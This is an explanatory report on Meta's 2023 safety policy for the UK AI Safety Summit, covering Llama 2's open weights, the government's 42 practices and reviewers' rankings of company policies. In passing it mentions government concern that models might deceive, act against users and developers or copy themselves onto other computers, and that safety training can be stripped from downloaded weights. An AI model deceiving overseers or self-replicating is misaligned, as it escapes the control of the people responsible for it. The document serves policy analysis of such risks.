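# Meta's AI safety policy document for the 2023 UK AI Safety Summit

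## What did the UK government ask Meta and other AI companies to publish?

The British government asked leading AI developers to set out their safety policies before the AI Safety Summit, a meeting of governments, companies, academics and civil society groups that it hosted at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. A safety policy is a company's written account of how it finds, limits and reports the risks of its models. Meta, the American company that owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, wrote a short one in October 2023. Meta (2023) is mostly about Llama 2, a language model the company had released that July, and the AI features in its consumer apps. Outside reviewers ranked Meta's answer last, though how much that ranking means depends partly on what the government had asked for and how firmly.

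### The summit and the request

The summit was about frontier AI, which the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) defined as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced models of the day. The government was most concerned about misuse, such as a model helping someone carry out a biological or cyber attack, and about losing control of advanced systems that people would want to keep in line with their values and intentions. It left bias, misinformation and mass automation mainly to domestic policy and other international talks. A company with a long record on privacy and fairness could therefore still have little to offer on the summit's main subject.

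On 4 September 2023 the UK government published five objectives for the AI Safety Summit. One was to work out what measures individual organisations should take to make frontier AI safer. Michelle Donelan, the Technology Secretary, opened formal preparations that week. By the end of the month she had asked the companies for their policies.

The request covered nine areas. On 27 October, the government released the companies' answers along with its own paper on the same areas, *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023). *Emerging Processes* breaks the nine areas into 42 practices that a company might adopt.

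| Area | What it covers | Practices | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible capability scaling | Deciding in advance which risks or abilities in a model would require new safeguards or a pause | 7 | Added by the UK |
| Model evaluations and red teaming | Measuring what a model can do, and trying as an adversary would to make it behave harmfully | 4 | White House Commitments |
| Model reporting and information sharing | Telling governments, other developers, users and the public about models and their risks | 3 | White House Commitments |
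| Security controls including securing model weights | Protecting AI systems, and the learned numbers that make up a trained model, from theft and leaks | 8 | White House Commitments |
| Reporting structure for vulnerabilities | Giving outsiders a way to report flaws | 3 | White House Commitments |
| Identifiers of AI-generated material | Watermarks and other ways to recognise what a model has made | 3 | White House Commitments |
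| Prioritising research on risks posed by AI | Studying the dangers and building defences against them | 4 | White House Commitments |
| Preventing and monitoring model misuse | Blocking harmful use, watching for it and responding to it | 6 | Added by the UK |
| Data input controls and audits | Checking training data for material that could make a model more dangerous | 4 | Added by the UK |

### What the companies had already promised

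Six of the nine areas matched voluntary pledges that seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) had made to the US government on 21 July 2023. The White House announced the pledges in *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Seven of the eight White House Commitments correspond to the six British areas, since the pledges on sharing information and on publishing reports about models fall under a single British heading. The eighth, a promise to use AI on problems such as climate change and cancer, has no counterpart in the British list.

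The White House Commitments were narrower than their headings suggest. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) states that, where the commitments mention particular models, they apply only to generative models more powerful overall than any then on the market, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. A new model that only equalled GPT-4 fell outside those commitments, though it would have counted as frontier AI under the British definition. The security pledge covers "proprietary and unreleased model weights", so a company that published a model's weights did not break it. Both limits matter for Meta because it relied on the commitments in several parts of its answer.

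The UK government asked more of companies in the three areas it added. Monitoring misuse and auditing training data are ongoing operational work, and under capability scaling a company must say in advance what would make it stop.

### What the 42 practices involve

Some of the practices are much more demanding than others. One of the three on identifiers is to explore databases of AI outputs that outsiders could search, though the UK government conceded in the same chapter that all known identifiers could be circumvented. A single practice on evaluations is to let independent experts test companies' models, and the government attached a long list of conditions to it. The testers should have enough time, be able to fine-tune the model (train it further on chosen examples), and have access to versions without safety measures, so that they can see what a user could do after getting round those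 measures.

Under the three reporting practices, a developer would tell the authorities before a large training run how much computing power it planned to use, what data it would train on and why it considered the run safe enough to begin. It would update them during training and report again at release. The eight security practices include protecting computer networks, screening staff and planning for incidents. Some of these are ordinary good practice for any large technology firm.

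The misuse chapter covers filters on a model's inputs and outputs, limits on users who behave suspiciously, and preparations to withdraw a model quickly if people use it to cause serious harm. The government also suggested that companies search their training data for information on weapons, private details, bias and abusive content, remove harmful material where appropriate, and invite outsiders to check the work. The research chapter appears the easiest to satisfy, because almost any large AI laboratory can point to some safety research.

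A company's tally out of 42 is a rough measure because it gives a searchable database of outputs the same weight as preparations to pause a dangerous training run. The government said it had not listed the processes in order of importance.

### What a full answer would contain: capability scaling

Responsible capability scaling is the clearest example of what the government wanted. A company might worry, for instance, that its next model could help criminals break into computer systems. Under the government's outline, it would assess that risk before training began, since even an unreleased model can do harm if someone steals or leaks it. It would assess the risk again before release, and again if it later retrained the model substantially or connected it to new tools. The assessments would cover unlikely but severe outcomes and draw on test results, the record of earlier models and the judgement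 of outside experts.

The company would then set a risk threshold, a level of risk that triggers a stated action when a model reaches it. The government wanted thresholds based on observations so specific that several people with the same information would agree on whether a model had reached one. A goal such as avoiding a significant increase in cyberattacks leaves too much room for disagreement, so the imaginary company might instead use a certain success rate on a fixed set of hacking tasks. The government advised setting thresholds conservatively, with a buffer, so that a model does not pass the dangerous level before the safeguards are ready. It acknowledged that the science of testing was not yet advanced enough for such tests to catch every risk, and suggested that companies also weigh expert forecasts and unexpected findings.

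The company would tie each threshold to safeguards that it must have in place before going further. For instance, it might tighten security around the model before letting even its own staff use it. Once the safeguards were in place, it would assess the remaining risk. It would notify the authorities when a model reached the threshold and again before releasing it. The safeguards would also have to suit the stage of deployment, because a trial inside the company carries different risks from a public launch. The government recommended taking small or reversible steps before large or irreversible ones.

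If a model reached the threshold and the safeguards were not ready, the company would pause training or cut back access. To prepare for this, the government suggested that companies warn customers in advance that they might lose access, and plan how to limit the disruption. It also wanted companies to share their risk assessment methods with the authorities and other developers, and to accept checks on whether they followed their own rules, through board approval, named people answerable for the main decisions, and independent audits.

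An answer of this kind helps outsiders hold the company accountable. They can check whether a later model exceeds a limit the company set for itself, which they couldn't do with only a general assurance that safety comes first.

Few companies could have written such an answer in October 2023, because the idea was new. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by an organisation that evaluates AI models, dates the first published policies of this type to September 2023, the month of Donelan's request. OpenAI (2023) described a "Preparedness Framework" that it was still developing. Microsoft reported that it and OpenAI had jointly defined capability levels that trigger a review before a model's first release, which is much less than a commitment to pause. A fair reader would not have expected a finished scheme from Meta either, but Meta could have stated which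 dangers it was watching for and what it would do if it found them.

### How binding was the list?

The government stressed that the list was not binding. It called the Emerging Processes paper a "potential menu" for a very small number of companies, told readers not to treat it as government policy, and left each organisation to judge which practices applied to it. It warned that some of the practices might "ultimately prove technically infeasible or undesirable". It also said that it had not designed capability scaling for models below the frontier.

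Yet the government also offered the paper as a guide to what good policy might look like, and said it wanted readers to be able to compare companies. Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues soon scored six of the companies' answers against all 42 practices. They described the practices as best practice that frontier AI companies "should be following", which is a stronger claim than the government made. A gap in a company's answer shows that the company did not describe a practice the government thought promising, but does not by itself show that the company should have adopted it.

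Another criticism was that the government had asked for too little. MIRI, a research institute that regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival, wrote in *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses* (2023) that most of the requests were fine but that independent risk assessments were "glaringly missing". The Emerging Processes paper partly addresses this objection by recommending outside testing and verification. However, both the request and the paper let each company decide how much risk is acceptable.

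### Who answered, and when

Meta seems to have finished its policy document a week before the government published the 42 practices. AGORA, an online archive of AI laws and policies, dates the document 20 October 2023. The government showed the companies the Emerging Processes paper before publication but did not say when, so Meta may or may not have had the list when it wrote the document.

Meta and OpenAI, whose text AGORA dates 26 October, both wrote about misuse under the heading "Post-deployment monitoring for patterns of misuse". The government's published heading is "Preventing and monitoring model misuse". The two companies most likely took their wording from the government's original request. If so, the government first asked how they monitored misuse after release, then added prevention to the list it published. Anyone assessing Meta against that list should make some allowance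 for the change.

Sources also differ on how many companies answered. The UK government's press release of 27 October, *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*, names six: Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta. The page on which the government collected the policies lists seven. The seventh is Inflection, a developer of personal AI assistants. AGORA dates Inflection (2023) to 30 October, and the government added it to the page without changing the page's date of 27 October. *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023), a minister's report to the UK Parliament on 9 November, also gives seven. The minister described the policies as a response to the Emerging Processes paper, but the companies were answering Donelan's September request, and Meta's policy, at least, preceded the paper.

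### Llama 2 and open weights

Most of the companies' answers concerned models that outsiders could use but not download. But Meta's main example was Llama 2, a large language model that learned to produce text from patterns in 2 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) from publicly available sources. Meta released it with open weights, so people could download the model weights and run the model on their own machines. Meta and many others called this "open source", though Meta had written its own licence for Llama 2 and listed forbidden uses.

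The usual alternative is API access, where the model stays on the developer's computers and users send it requests. OpenAI wrote that it shared the weights of its most powerful models with nobody except Microsoft. With API access, a developer can monitor requests, filter replies, cut off a user or withdraw the model. Once people have downloaded the weights, the developer loses most of that control. Those people can remove the safeguards, retrain the model for their own purposes and keep their copies whatever the developer later decides. Researchers can also study and alter the model directly, without needing the developer's permission for each experiment.

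People can use the same model through a hosted service or by running their own copy. Microsoft hosted Llama 2 on its platform with a safety filter on by default, but the filter did not cover copies running elsewhere. Several of the government's practices on misuse, such as restricting suspicious users or rolling back a dangerous model, assume that the developer has the only copy of the model, which was not the case for Meta with Llama 2.

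## What does Meta's document say, and what does it leave out?

Meta answered under all nine headings, but the answers are very uneven. It described in some detail how it had tested and documented Llama 2. Its whole answer on monitoring misuse was "See response above." It gave no rule under capability scaling for deciding when a model would be too dangerous to train or release.

The AGORA archive's copy of the policy is an unofficial plain-text version collected in September 2024, and it may omit footnotes and tables. It also lacks an annex that Meta refers to for supporting publications.

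### Capability scaling

Meta began by saying that its Fundamental AI Research team had spent a decade working on safer AI systems and that its Responsible AI Team worked on issues such as privacy and fairness. It then cited the White House Commitments, which it said reflected "things that we have been building into our products for years", and said it looked forward to discussing the next generation of AI at the summit.

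In this answer, Meta did not name a dangerous ability it was watching for, a risk threshold, a safeguard it would add if a model reached that threshold, or a condition for pausing. The White House Commitments do not supply the missing details, because none of the eight pledges includes setting thresholds. Meta still relied on them heavily, repeating one passage about them almost word for word in its answers on capability scaling, reporting, vulnerabilities and security.

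Meta could have argued, but did not, that the government designed capability scaling for frontier models and that Llama 2 was arguably not one. In *Llama 2*, Meta's paper introducing the model, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) reported that its largest version scored 68.9% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, against 86.4% for GPT-4. The gap was wider on a programming test, at 29.9% against 67.0%. But the government had asked for policies, which should cover a company's next model as well as its last one, and Meta itself wrote of a future with "increasingly capable systems".

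Meta also left out its best piece of evidence, which was that it had delayed releasing a version of Llama 2 with 34 billion parameters, or weights. Touvron and colleagues explained in a footnote that Meta had not had time to red team the model sufficiently. This falls short of a risk threshold, since Meta held the model back because of unfinished tests rather than a worrying result, and it released a larger version with 70 billion parameters. Still, Meta could have begun to answer the government's question by stating a general rule that it releases no model before red teaming is complete.

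### Evaluations and red teaming

In its most detailed answer, Meta divided the risks it had considered into illicit and criminal activities, such as terrorism and human trafficking; hateful and harmful activities, such as defamation and self-harm; and unqualified advice on medicine, money or law. It had tried several kinds of attack for each category, including false premises, misspellings, metaphors, role play and prompts in languages other than English.

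Both lists come almost word for word from Touvron and colleagues, who used them to instruct the people writing hostile prompts for the model's safety training. They mainly cover topics on which a chatbot might produce harmful text and ways to get it to do so. The government also wanted companies to measure dangerous abilities, such as hacking, deception and help with weapons, and to check whether a model might act against the wishes of its users and developers, for instance by copying itself onto other computers. Meta did not mention deception by a model or self-copying, although the White House had included self-replication among the things red teams should examine.

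Meta wrote one sentence about weapons, saying that it had run "specific tests" of whether its models could help someone produce nuclear, biological, chemical or cyber weapons, and that the findings "were marginal and were mitigated". The same sentence appears in the Llama 2 paper. Neither Meta nor its researchers explained how many tests they had run, what counted as marginal or how they had mitigated the findings. In the paper, Meta's researchers listed some of the red teamers' fields of expertise, including cybersecurity and election fraud but not biology, chemistry or nuclear science. They also promised to continue this kind of testing, but Meta left that promise out of its answer to the government. A marginal result is plausible for a model well behind GPT-4, but outsiders could not check it from what Meta published.

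The claim of mitigation is harder to accept, because Meta had published Llama 2 both with and without safety training. On ToxiGen, a test of how often a model produces toxic language about different groups, the largest chat version produced it 0.01% of the time, while the largest base version, which had no safety training, did so 24.6% of the time. Touvron and colleagues told developers to deploy the base version only after significant safety tuning, but someone who wants harmful output has reason to ignore that advice. If Meta addressed the weapons findings through safety training, it protected only the chat version.

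In other respects Meta undersold its work. It told the government that employees, contract workers and external vendors had taken part in the red teaming, but not that there were over 350 of them or that they had tested successive versions over several months. On the version with 7 billion parameters, each tester at first found an average of 1.8 prompts an hour that produced a violating answer, which fell to 0.45 after several rounds of testing and retraining. The government wanted repeated testing of this kind. However, Meta also did not tell the government that all of the red teaming looked for harmful answers in English.

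Meta also submitted its model to a public exercise at DEFCON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas, where over 2,500 people tested models from several companies. The exercise was in August 2023, after Meta released Llama 2. The UK government considered outside evaluation particularly important before deployment, when the results can still inform a decision that can't be reversed.

### Reporting

Meta had more to report in this area than in most others. With Llama 2 it had published a research paper, a model card and a Responsible Use Guide. The model card summarises the model's design, intended uses, training and test results. Meta said the guide explains the model to non-experts and gives developers advice on training data, fine-tuning, prompts, outputs and the design of user interactions. The licence includes an acceptable use policy that lists prohibited uses. For its consumer products, Meta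 had added two "system cards", on text and image generation, to an existing 22.

These publications cover much of what the UK government wanted companies to tell users and the public. The government also wanted companies to report training runs, safety incidents and near misses to the authorities. Meta quoted its White House pledge to work towards sharing information with companies and governments, but gave no example of anything it had told a government privately.

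### Vulnerabilities and misuse

Meta listed four ways to report problems with Llama 2: a page on the software site GitHub for faults in the model, a web form for risky content, a page for bugs and security concerns, and an email address for unlicensed use or breaches of the acceptable use policy. People using its apps could also flag an AI's reply or image as harmful. Human reviewers would check these reports, and Meta would use the results in further training.

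The government had asked for clear public channels for reporting flaws, and Meta had them. Meta also quoted the White House pledge on bounties, but did not say whether it would pay anyone for finding unsafe behaviour in Llama 2. It did not explain how it would decide when to make a serious flaw public, or when to warn governments and other companies about one.

In the same answer, Meta argued that openness makes AI safer because thousands of outside contributors can find risks faster and help mitigate them. The claim about finding risks is persuasive, and the government also saw more opportunities for independent evaluation of open models. The claim about mitigation is weaker. When volunteers find a security flaw in ordinary open-source software, the maintainers can publish a fix, and users have good reason to install it because the flaw threatens them. But a flaw that helps people misuse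 a language model mostly threatens others, and anyone who wants to exploit it can keep the old copy.

Meta's answer on misuse is "See response above", which refers to these channels. The email address is relevant because it lets outsiders report abuse that Meta cannot see. But the government had listed six practices on misuse, and Meta could have addressed nearly all of them for its own chatbots, since it ran those systems itself. Its answer on training data even mentions that automated tools and people reviewed users' conversations with the chatbots, partly to keep personal information out of replies.

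Meta also had two sources on safeguards, either of which would have made a better answer than a cross-reference. Meta's *Building generative AI responsibly* (2023), which the document cites elsewhere, divides an AI product into layers where developers can add protections. Touvron and colleagues mention sample code for Llama 2 that helps developers apply basic safety techniques to user inputs and model outputs.

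### Security

Meta said in general terms that it physically secured its computing environments and matched its protections, including programmes to detect threats from insiders, to the sensitivity of each project. It also promised to treat the unreleased weights of frontier systems as core intellectual property, to limit access to staff whose jobs required it, and to work with the weights in a suitably secure environment. This promise closely follows the wording of the White House pledge. It did not apply to Llama 2, whose weights Meta had already published.

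Meta limited the promise to frontier systems "as defined in the White House Commitments", but there were two definitions and Meta did not specify which it meant, so whether its next model would have been covered depends on the definition used. The July wording left out a model that only equalled GPT-4. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) explains that when eight more companies signed in September, the White House changed the scope to models more powerful than the signing company's own best. That would have included a Meta model that only equalled GPT-4.

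Wang and colleagues later gave Meta 0% for the security of its model weights, based on evidence companies had published by the end of 2024. The zero meant they had found too little public documentation. They acknowledged that a company might be keeping its commitment without publishing proof, and that disclosing too much about security can weaken it.

### Labelling, research and data

Meta's document describes labelling in the company's own apps. Meta told people when they were talking to an AI, put a visible watermark on pictures from its image generator, and was starting to record an image's origin in the file. These concrete measures do not cover text that other people generate with Llama 2. The government accepted that text is particularly difficult to watermark.

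Under research, Meta mostly listed collaborations:

- Open Loop, a programme in which companies and policymakers try out draft rules, was about to test an American government framework for managing AI risk.
- A new community of academics would study the privacy, safety and security of large language models.
- Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, had used Llama 2 to test a draft guide to managing the risks of general-purpose AI.

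Such work may well improve regulation. But the government had also asked for research into how models work internally and how to keep them under control, and Meta described no project of its own on either.

Meta's answer on training data is almost entirely about privacy. Meta says it kept its users' data out of Llama 2 and excluded some websites that contain a lot of personal information, but used public Facebook and Instagram posts to train the models behind its new app features. It does not mention searching the data for material that could make a model dangerous, such as information on making weapons.

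Touvron and colleagues stated that they had done no additional filtering of the training data. Their reasons were that a model that has seen hate speech can be better at detecting it, that heavy filtering can accidentally remove some demographic groups from the data, and that an unfiltered model needs fewer examples in safety training. These reasons are about offensive language and do not obviously extend to instructions for making weapons. Filtering is also one of the few safeguards that remain after someone downloads a model, because that person would have to supply the missing knowledge, not just undo the model's training to refuse. The UK government pointed out that filtering is imperfect, since a model may work out things that were not in its training data.

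### How far do open weights explain the gaps?

Several of the government's practices depend on being able to reverse a decision that turns out badly. The government gave open release as its example of irreversible deployment, and warned that users might remove a published model's safeguards and also add dangerous abilities to it. It limited its chapter on misuse to models that companies offer through an API.

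Yet the government also wrote that the benefits of open release to researchers, including those working on AI safety, may in some cases outweigh the risks. It added that open access to low-risk models could improve understanding by letting more people test them. On this view, whether to release a model openly depends on how dangerous it is, so a company that favours open release needs a way to assess that danger.

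Meta accepted part of this. "Not every model or technology is appropriate for open source licences," it wrote, but it did not explain how it decided which ones were. It argued that openness lets academics, civil society groups and others contribute their knowledge, help to ensure that models behave as society expects, and speed up improvements. Touvron and colleagues made the broader economic case that small businesses can build on a free model, that expertise spreads beyond the largest companies, and that others need not repeat training that took 3.3 million hours of processor time. These benefits are real, but most would also follow from publishing a dangerous model, so they do not help anyone decide which models are safe to publish.

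Open weights explain only some of what is missing from Meta's answers:

| Practice the government listed | Do open weights prevent it? |
|---|---|
| Restricting suspicious users | Yes, on copies that others run, though Meta could still try to enforce its licence |
| Withdrawing a dangerous model | Yes. Meta can stop offering downloads but cannot recall copies |
| Filtering inputs and outputs | Partly. Meta can supply filters, but users can leave them out |
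| Watching for patterns of misuse | Partly. Meta has to rely on outside reports and public evidence |
| Starting with a small or reversible release | No. Meta could offer API access first and publish the weights later |
| Letting outsiders test a version without safeguards before release | No |
| Searching training data for dangerous material | No |
| Telling governments about a model before training and release | No |
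| Setting risk thresholds | No |

Risk thresholds are arguably more useful to a company that publishes its models' weights than to one that does not, because a company cannot take back weights it has published. Meta could have written, for example, that it would withhold a model's weights if outside experts found that a version without safeguards gave substantial help with making a biological weapon. This rule would have allowed Meta to release Llama 2 if the weapons findings were as marginal as Meta reported. Meta later adopted a framework that covers planning, evaluation and then the decision on release.

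## Why did outside reviewers rank Meta's document last, and how sound are the rankings?

Two sets of reviewers ranked Meta's document last before the summit opened, and a third later put it at the bottom alongside Inflection's. The reviewers had quite different ideas of what a good safety policy looks like, so their agreement makes Meta's low ranking more credible, though less than it first appears, because they had read each other's work.

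### The Leverhulme Centre's scorecard

The most detailed comparison came from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a research centre at the University of Cambridge. Its *Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best practice*, by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues, scored six companies against the government's 42 practices. The fifteen scorers included AI researchers, forecasters, regulation experts and people who work on the security of language models. A company received 2 points for each practice its policy met, 1 for each it "maybe" met and 0 for each it failed to meet, for a maximum of 84. At least two people checked each score. The government published the policies on a Friday, and the scores were out by the following Tuesday.

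| Company | Score | Nearest points out of 84 | Grade | Where it mainly lost points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 82% | 69 | B | Training data |
| Google DeepMind | 75% | 63 | C | Capability scaling |
| Microsoft | 75% | 63 | C | Capability scaling |
| OpenAI | 74% | 62 | C | Capability scaling |
| Amazon | 58% | 49 | E | Reporting |
| Meta | 48% | 40 | F | Security and misuse |

Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI are within one point of each other, which is effectively a tie. Meta, however, is nine points behind Amazon, so the scorers would have had to mark it one step higher on nine practices for it to catch up. Meta's F is much less secure than its last place, because two more marks of "maybe" would have raised it to an E, which began at 50%, or 42 points.

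Meta did well on research into AI risks, its best area, but it was hard to stand out there. Every company met the practice of conducting safety research, and Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues suspected that the government had worded it too broadly.

The document's two worst areas, security and misuse, also carried a lot of weight. They contain 14 of the 42 practices, a third of the available points, while research has only four. If the reviewers had weighted the nine areas equally, security and misuse would have made up 22% of the total. The government split security into eight practices and reporting into three, but it did not say that security mattered more than twice as much as reporting.

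The reviewers linked the marks Meta lost on misuse and security to its stance on open source, but this explains the misuse marks better than the security marks. Most of the security practices, such as checking suppliers, training staff and planning for incidents, apply whether or not a company publishes its model's weights. Meta presumably does many of these things, as any firm of its size would, but it described its security only in general terms. By contrast, the reviewers particularly praised Amazon's account of how it physically protects its data centres.

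Even so, security and misuse can't account for all the points Meta lost. It lost about 44, and the two areas together are worth 28, so it lost at least 16 in other areas.

The totals also suggest that the scorers were fairly lenient. Meta had written least of substance about capability scaling, security and misuse. Those three areas are worth 42 points in total, and so are the other six. If Meta had scored nothing in the first three, it would have needed 40 of the 42 points in the rest. That is very unlikely, because the other six areas include letting outsiders examine the training data, a practice no company met, and sharing information with governments, where the reviewers found all the companies weak. The reviewers must therefore have given Meta some credit for scaling, security or misuse.

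Some of that credit may have come from the middle mark, a 1, which scorers gave when they were unsure whether a policy met a practice. A vague promise could therefore earn as much as a clear description of half the practice. A company that wrote nothing about a practice would probably get 0, even if its engineers followed it every day.

### What Soares, Gray and Mowshowitz thought

Nate Soares of MIRI published a ranking on 31 October, alongside one by Matthew Gray, who had read the policies more closely. Soares put Anthropic first, with OpenAI close behind, then Google DeepMind and Microsoft some way back, then Amazon, and Meta far below Amazon. Gray considered Anthropic and OpenAI about equal and saw a wider gap between Google DeepMind and Microsoft, but he agreed about Meta. His entire comment on its policy was "Believes in open source; fighting the brief at several points."

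Fighting the brief means disputing the question instead of answering it. Gray gave no examples, but the description fits a passage under the heading on reporting vulnerabilities well, where Meta argued that openness makes AI safer.

Soares was a much harsher judge than the Leverhulme group. He wrote that he had only skimmed the policies, that none was close to adequate, and that he would have given every company an F. He wants an indefinite halt to progress towards AI that is smarter than humans, and he held that publishing model weights already did more harm than good in 2023. Meta's main example was an open-weights model, so even a better document was unlikely to impress him, and his low opinion of the policy partly reflects his view of open weights.

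Gray wrote that there is little to compare unless a company disputes the brief or gives an obviously foolish answer. If one company offers up to $15,000 for reports of flaws, another offers up to $20,000, and a third gives no figure, a reader learns almost nothing about which is safer. He and Soares therefore also considered what they knew of the companies' records and other statements. That makes sense for judging companies, but it means their rankings are not based on the documents alone.

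Gray also seems to have overlooked a point in Meta's favour when he, like Soares, ranked it far below Microsoft. He persuaded Soares to move Google DeepMind above Microsoft, partly because Google DeepMind had mentioned the danger that a model could help build a biological weapon, while Microsoft, by his account, never mentioned biological or nuclear risks. Meta's document had only one sentence on weapons tests, and it gave no details, but Meta still did better than Microsoft on this point.

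The third review, *On responsible scaling policies (RSPs)* (2023) by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, appeared some weeks after the summit. Mowshowitz accepted the Leverhulme ranking, except that he thought OpenAI clearly deserved second place. He disliked the method of marking one answer at a time, and wrote that "reality does not grade on a curve". He grouped Meta with Inflection, which the other reviewers had not assessed, as companies with no intention of acting responsibly.

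Mowshowitz's most serious criticism was that Meta would not promise to withhold a model's weights if the model proved capable enough to be dangerous. This is a fair description of the document, and the missing promise is probably its most important gap. He also objected that Meta's red teaming offered little protection, because people can quickly strip the safety training from a model they have downloaded.

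But Mowshowitz also claimed that Meta had no intention of stopping unless forced. The document does not support this, since Meta had written that some models are unsuitable for open release. He partly excused Amazon because it was not building frontier models and so did not yet need a serious policy. He could have considered the same excuse for Meta, since Llama 2 was well behind GPT-4, but it would have been weaker because Meta expected to build more capable models.

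The reviewers' agreement should carry less weight because their rankings were not fully independent. Soares and Gray had discussed their rankings and had seen the Leverhulme scores, and Mowshowitz had read both reviews. The reviewers were also mostly people who worry about advanced AI, and the Leverhulme group's listed backgrounds do not include developing open models. A reviewer who shared Meta's view of openness might have given it more credit for letting outsiders study Llama 2. Still, the reviewers did not simply copy one another, since they placed OpenAI anywhere from joint first to fourth, while Meta's position barely changed.

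### Had the companies seen the list?

The Leverhulme group treated the 42 practices as a standard that companies should meet, although the UK government had offered them as options to choose from. The group had some excuse, because the government itself referred in its press release to "best practices" that might be useful for managing the risks of many AI systems.

The timing is a bigger problem, because outsiders cannot tell whether Meta had seen the list before it finished its answer. It would therefore be unfair to read every omission as a refusal.

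Anthropic's result suggests that at least one company did not consult the list while writing. Anthropic came first overall, but most of the points it lost were on training data, because it seems to have thought the government was asking only about users' data. The list describes searching training data for dangerous information, so a company following it would have been unlikely to make that mistake. Meta's answer on training data was also mostly about privacy, and Meta may have misread the request in the same way.

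This makes all the percentages less reliable, but it would explain why Meta came last only if other companies had used the list and Meta had not. OpenAI scored 74% even though it kept what was probably the government's earlier heading for misuse, which suggests that it had not rewritten its answer to fit the final list.

### How much did the misuse practices cost Meta?

Meta has a better complaint about the marks for misuse. Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues quoted a paragraph in the government's list on how hard it is to prevent misuse of open models. They left out the sentence just before it, in which the government limited the chapter to models offered through an API. They then counted all six practices in Meta's total.

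Only two of the six, restricting suspicious users and withdrawing a dangerous model, depend on controlling every copy of a model. All six applied to Meta's own chatbots, so removing any of them from its score is generous. The published article gives only totals, not marks for each practice, but the totals are enough to set limits on what the scores could have been:

| Practices counted | Meta | Amazon |
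|---|---|---|
| All 42 | 48% | 58% |
| All except restricting users and withdrawing models | 45–50% | 56–61% |
| All except the six on misuse | 39–56% | 51–68% |

Removing the six misuse practices lowers the maximum score from 84 points to 72. Meta scored 40 points in total, so its score without those practices would be between 39% (if it had earned all 12 misuse points) and 56% (if it had earned none). The true figure is probably towards the upper end, because misuse was one of Meta's worst areas. If Meta earned four misuse points or fewer, it would have reached at least 50% and received an E.

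Meta's last place is harder to change. If the reviewers had left out only the two practices that depend on controlling every copy, Meta would have stayed behind Amazon regardless of the individual marks. If they had left out all six misuse practices, Meta could have overtaken Amazon only if Amazon had scored at least ten points more than Meta on them. No company met the practice on withdrawing models, so Amazon had at most 11 points. A ten-point gap would have required nearly perfect marks for Amazon and no more than one point for Meta. The reviewers described Amazon's policy as short and lacking in detail, so Meta would almost certainly still have come last.

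The comparison becomes much closer if security is left out as well. The two excluded areas cover 14 practices and could quite possibly account for a ten-point gap, since the reviewers praised Amazon on security and marked Meta down in both areas. Amazon also lost points for not mentioning model cards, which Meta had published for Llama 2. Across the other seven areas, Meta may have matched or beaten Amazon.

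Most of the security practices have nothing to do with open weights, though, so there is no good reason to excuse Meta from them. The calculation shows only that Meta's last place on the scorecard may have depended on two areas, and Meta could easily have written a better answer in one of them.

### The documents and the companies' conduct

The scorecard measured what companies had written, and Meta had left out details that might have earned it points, including the scale of its red teaming. A fuller answer could plausibly have gained the two points that separated an F from an E without any change in Meta's practices.

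A company can also write an impressive policy and then ignore it. Soares raised this objection to the whole exercise, arguing that companies' behavior is what matters and that independent experts should estimate the risks companies create. Later ratings of companies draw on different evidence and can give different results. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), for instance, moved Meta up from sixth place to fourth, but that is weak evidence about whether reviewers were right about the 2023 document.

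On capability scaling, the documents differed in substance. Anthropic had already published a policy with a test that others could check. As Mowshowitz described it, a model would trigger stricter safeguards if it passed at least half of a set of tasks on acting autonomously, and a single success in ten attempts counted as a pass. Anthropic also promised to plan its finances so that it could afford to pause training. Mowshowitz still found the policy inadequate because it identified no result that would make a model too dangerous to train once security was good enough.

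Google DeepMind and OpenAI had no finished policy of this kind, but both wrote that they were preparing one, and Microsoft referred to OpenAI's. The reviewers marked all three down for not yet having a finished policy. Meta had not even said it was working on one, though publishing Llama 2's weights did not prevent it from doing so.

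## What did Meta do at Bletchley Park and afterwards?

Meta sent Nick Clegg, its president of global affairs and a former British deputy prime minister, to the summit. As the summit opened, he told the BBC it was a "worthwhile endeavour", according to The New Daily's *Meta warns AI could interfere with 2024 UK elections*. But he worried that speculation about the distant future would crowd out nearer problems, and he wanted governments and companies to start work at once on how people might use AI to interfere in the 2024 elections.

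Clegg was blunter at an event in London. Hogg (2023), in *Meta exec and former U.K. Deputy Prime Minister compares AI fears*, reported that he likened the alarm about AI to past moral panics over video games, radio, the bicycle and the internet. As evidence, Clegg said people had predicted ten years earlier that self-driving vehicles would by now have replaced truck drivers, yet the United States was short of drivers.

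Forecasts about AI have also underestimated its progress. One of the summit's roundtables concluded that the latest models were far more capable than many people had predicted a few years before. Clegg had stronger support for his view that the models of the day did not threaten human existence. Another roundtable agreed, but it could not rule out such a threat from future models, which were the summit's main concern.

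### What the roundtables concluded

The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) collects the chairs' summaries of eight roundtables held on 1 November. The government published the summaries as the summit's host, not as statements of its own policy. They do not record who argued what, so they do not show what Meta told the other participants.

Two of the summaries are directly relevant to Meta's policy document. In one, the roundtable on unpredictable advances accepted that open models help research and transparency, but warned that nobody can withdraw a dangerous model after its release. It called for an open discussion to balance the risks and benefits. Meta had argued for openness in its document without addressing the problem that a release can't be undone.

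Michelle Donelan chaired the roundtable on responsible capability scaling. It credited the companies with significant progress but concluded that their policies had to develop further "in months, not years", and that even good policies would not replace regulation. Meta published a policy with risk thresholds fifteen months later.

### Did Meta promise to let the UK test its models?

On 2 November, governments and companies discussed safety testing. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the chair's statement from that session, lists Meta among ten industry participants. The governments and companies recognised the importance of working together to test the next generation of models for risks to national security, safety and society, and acknowledged that developers should assess the risks of new models before and after deployment.

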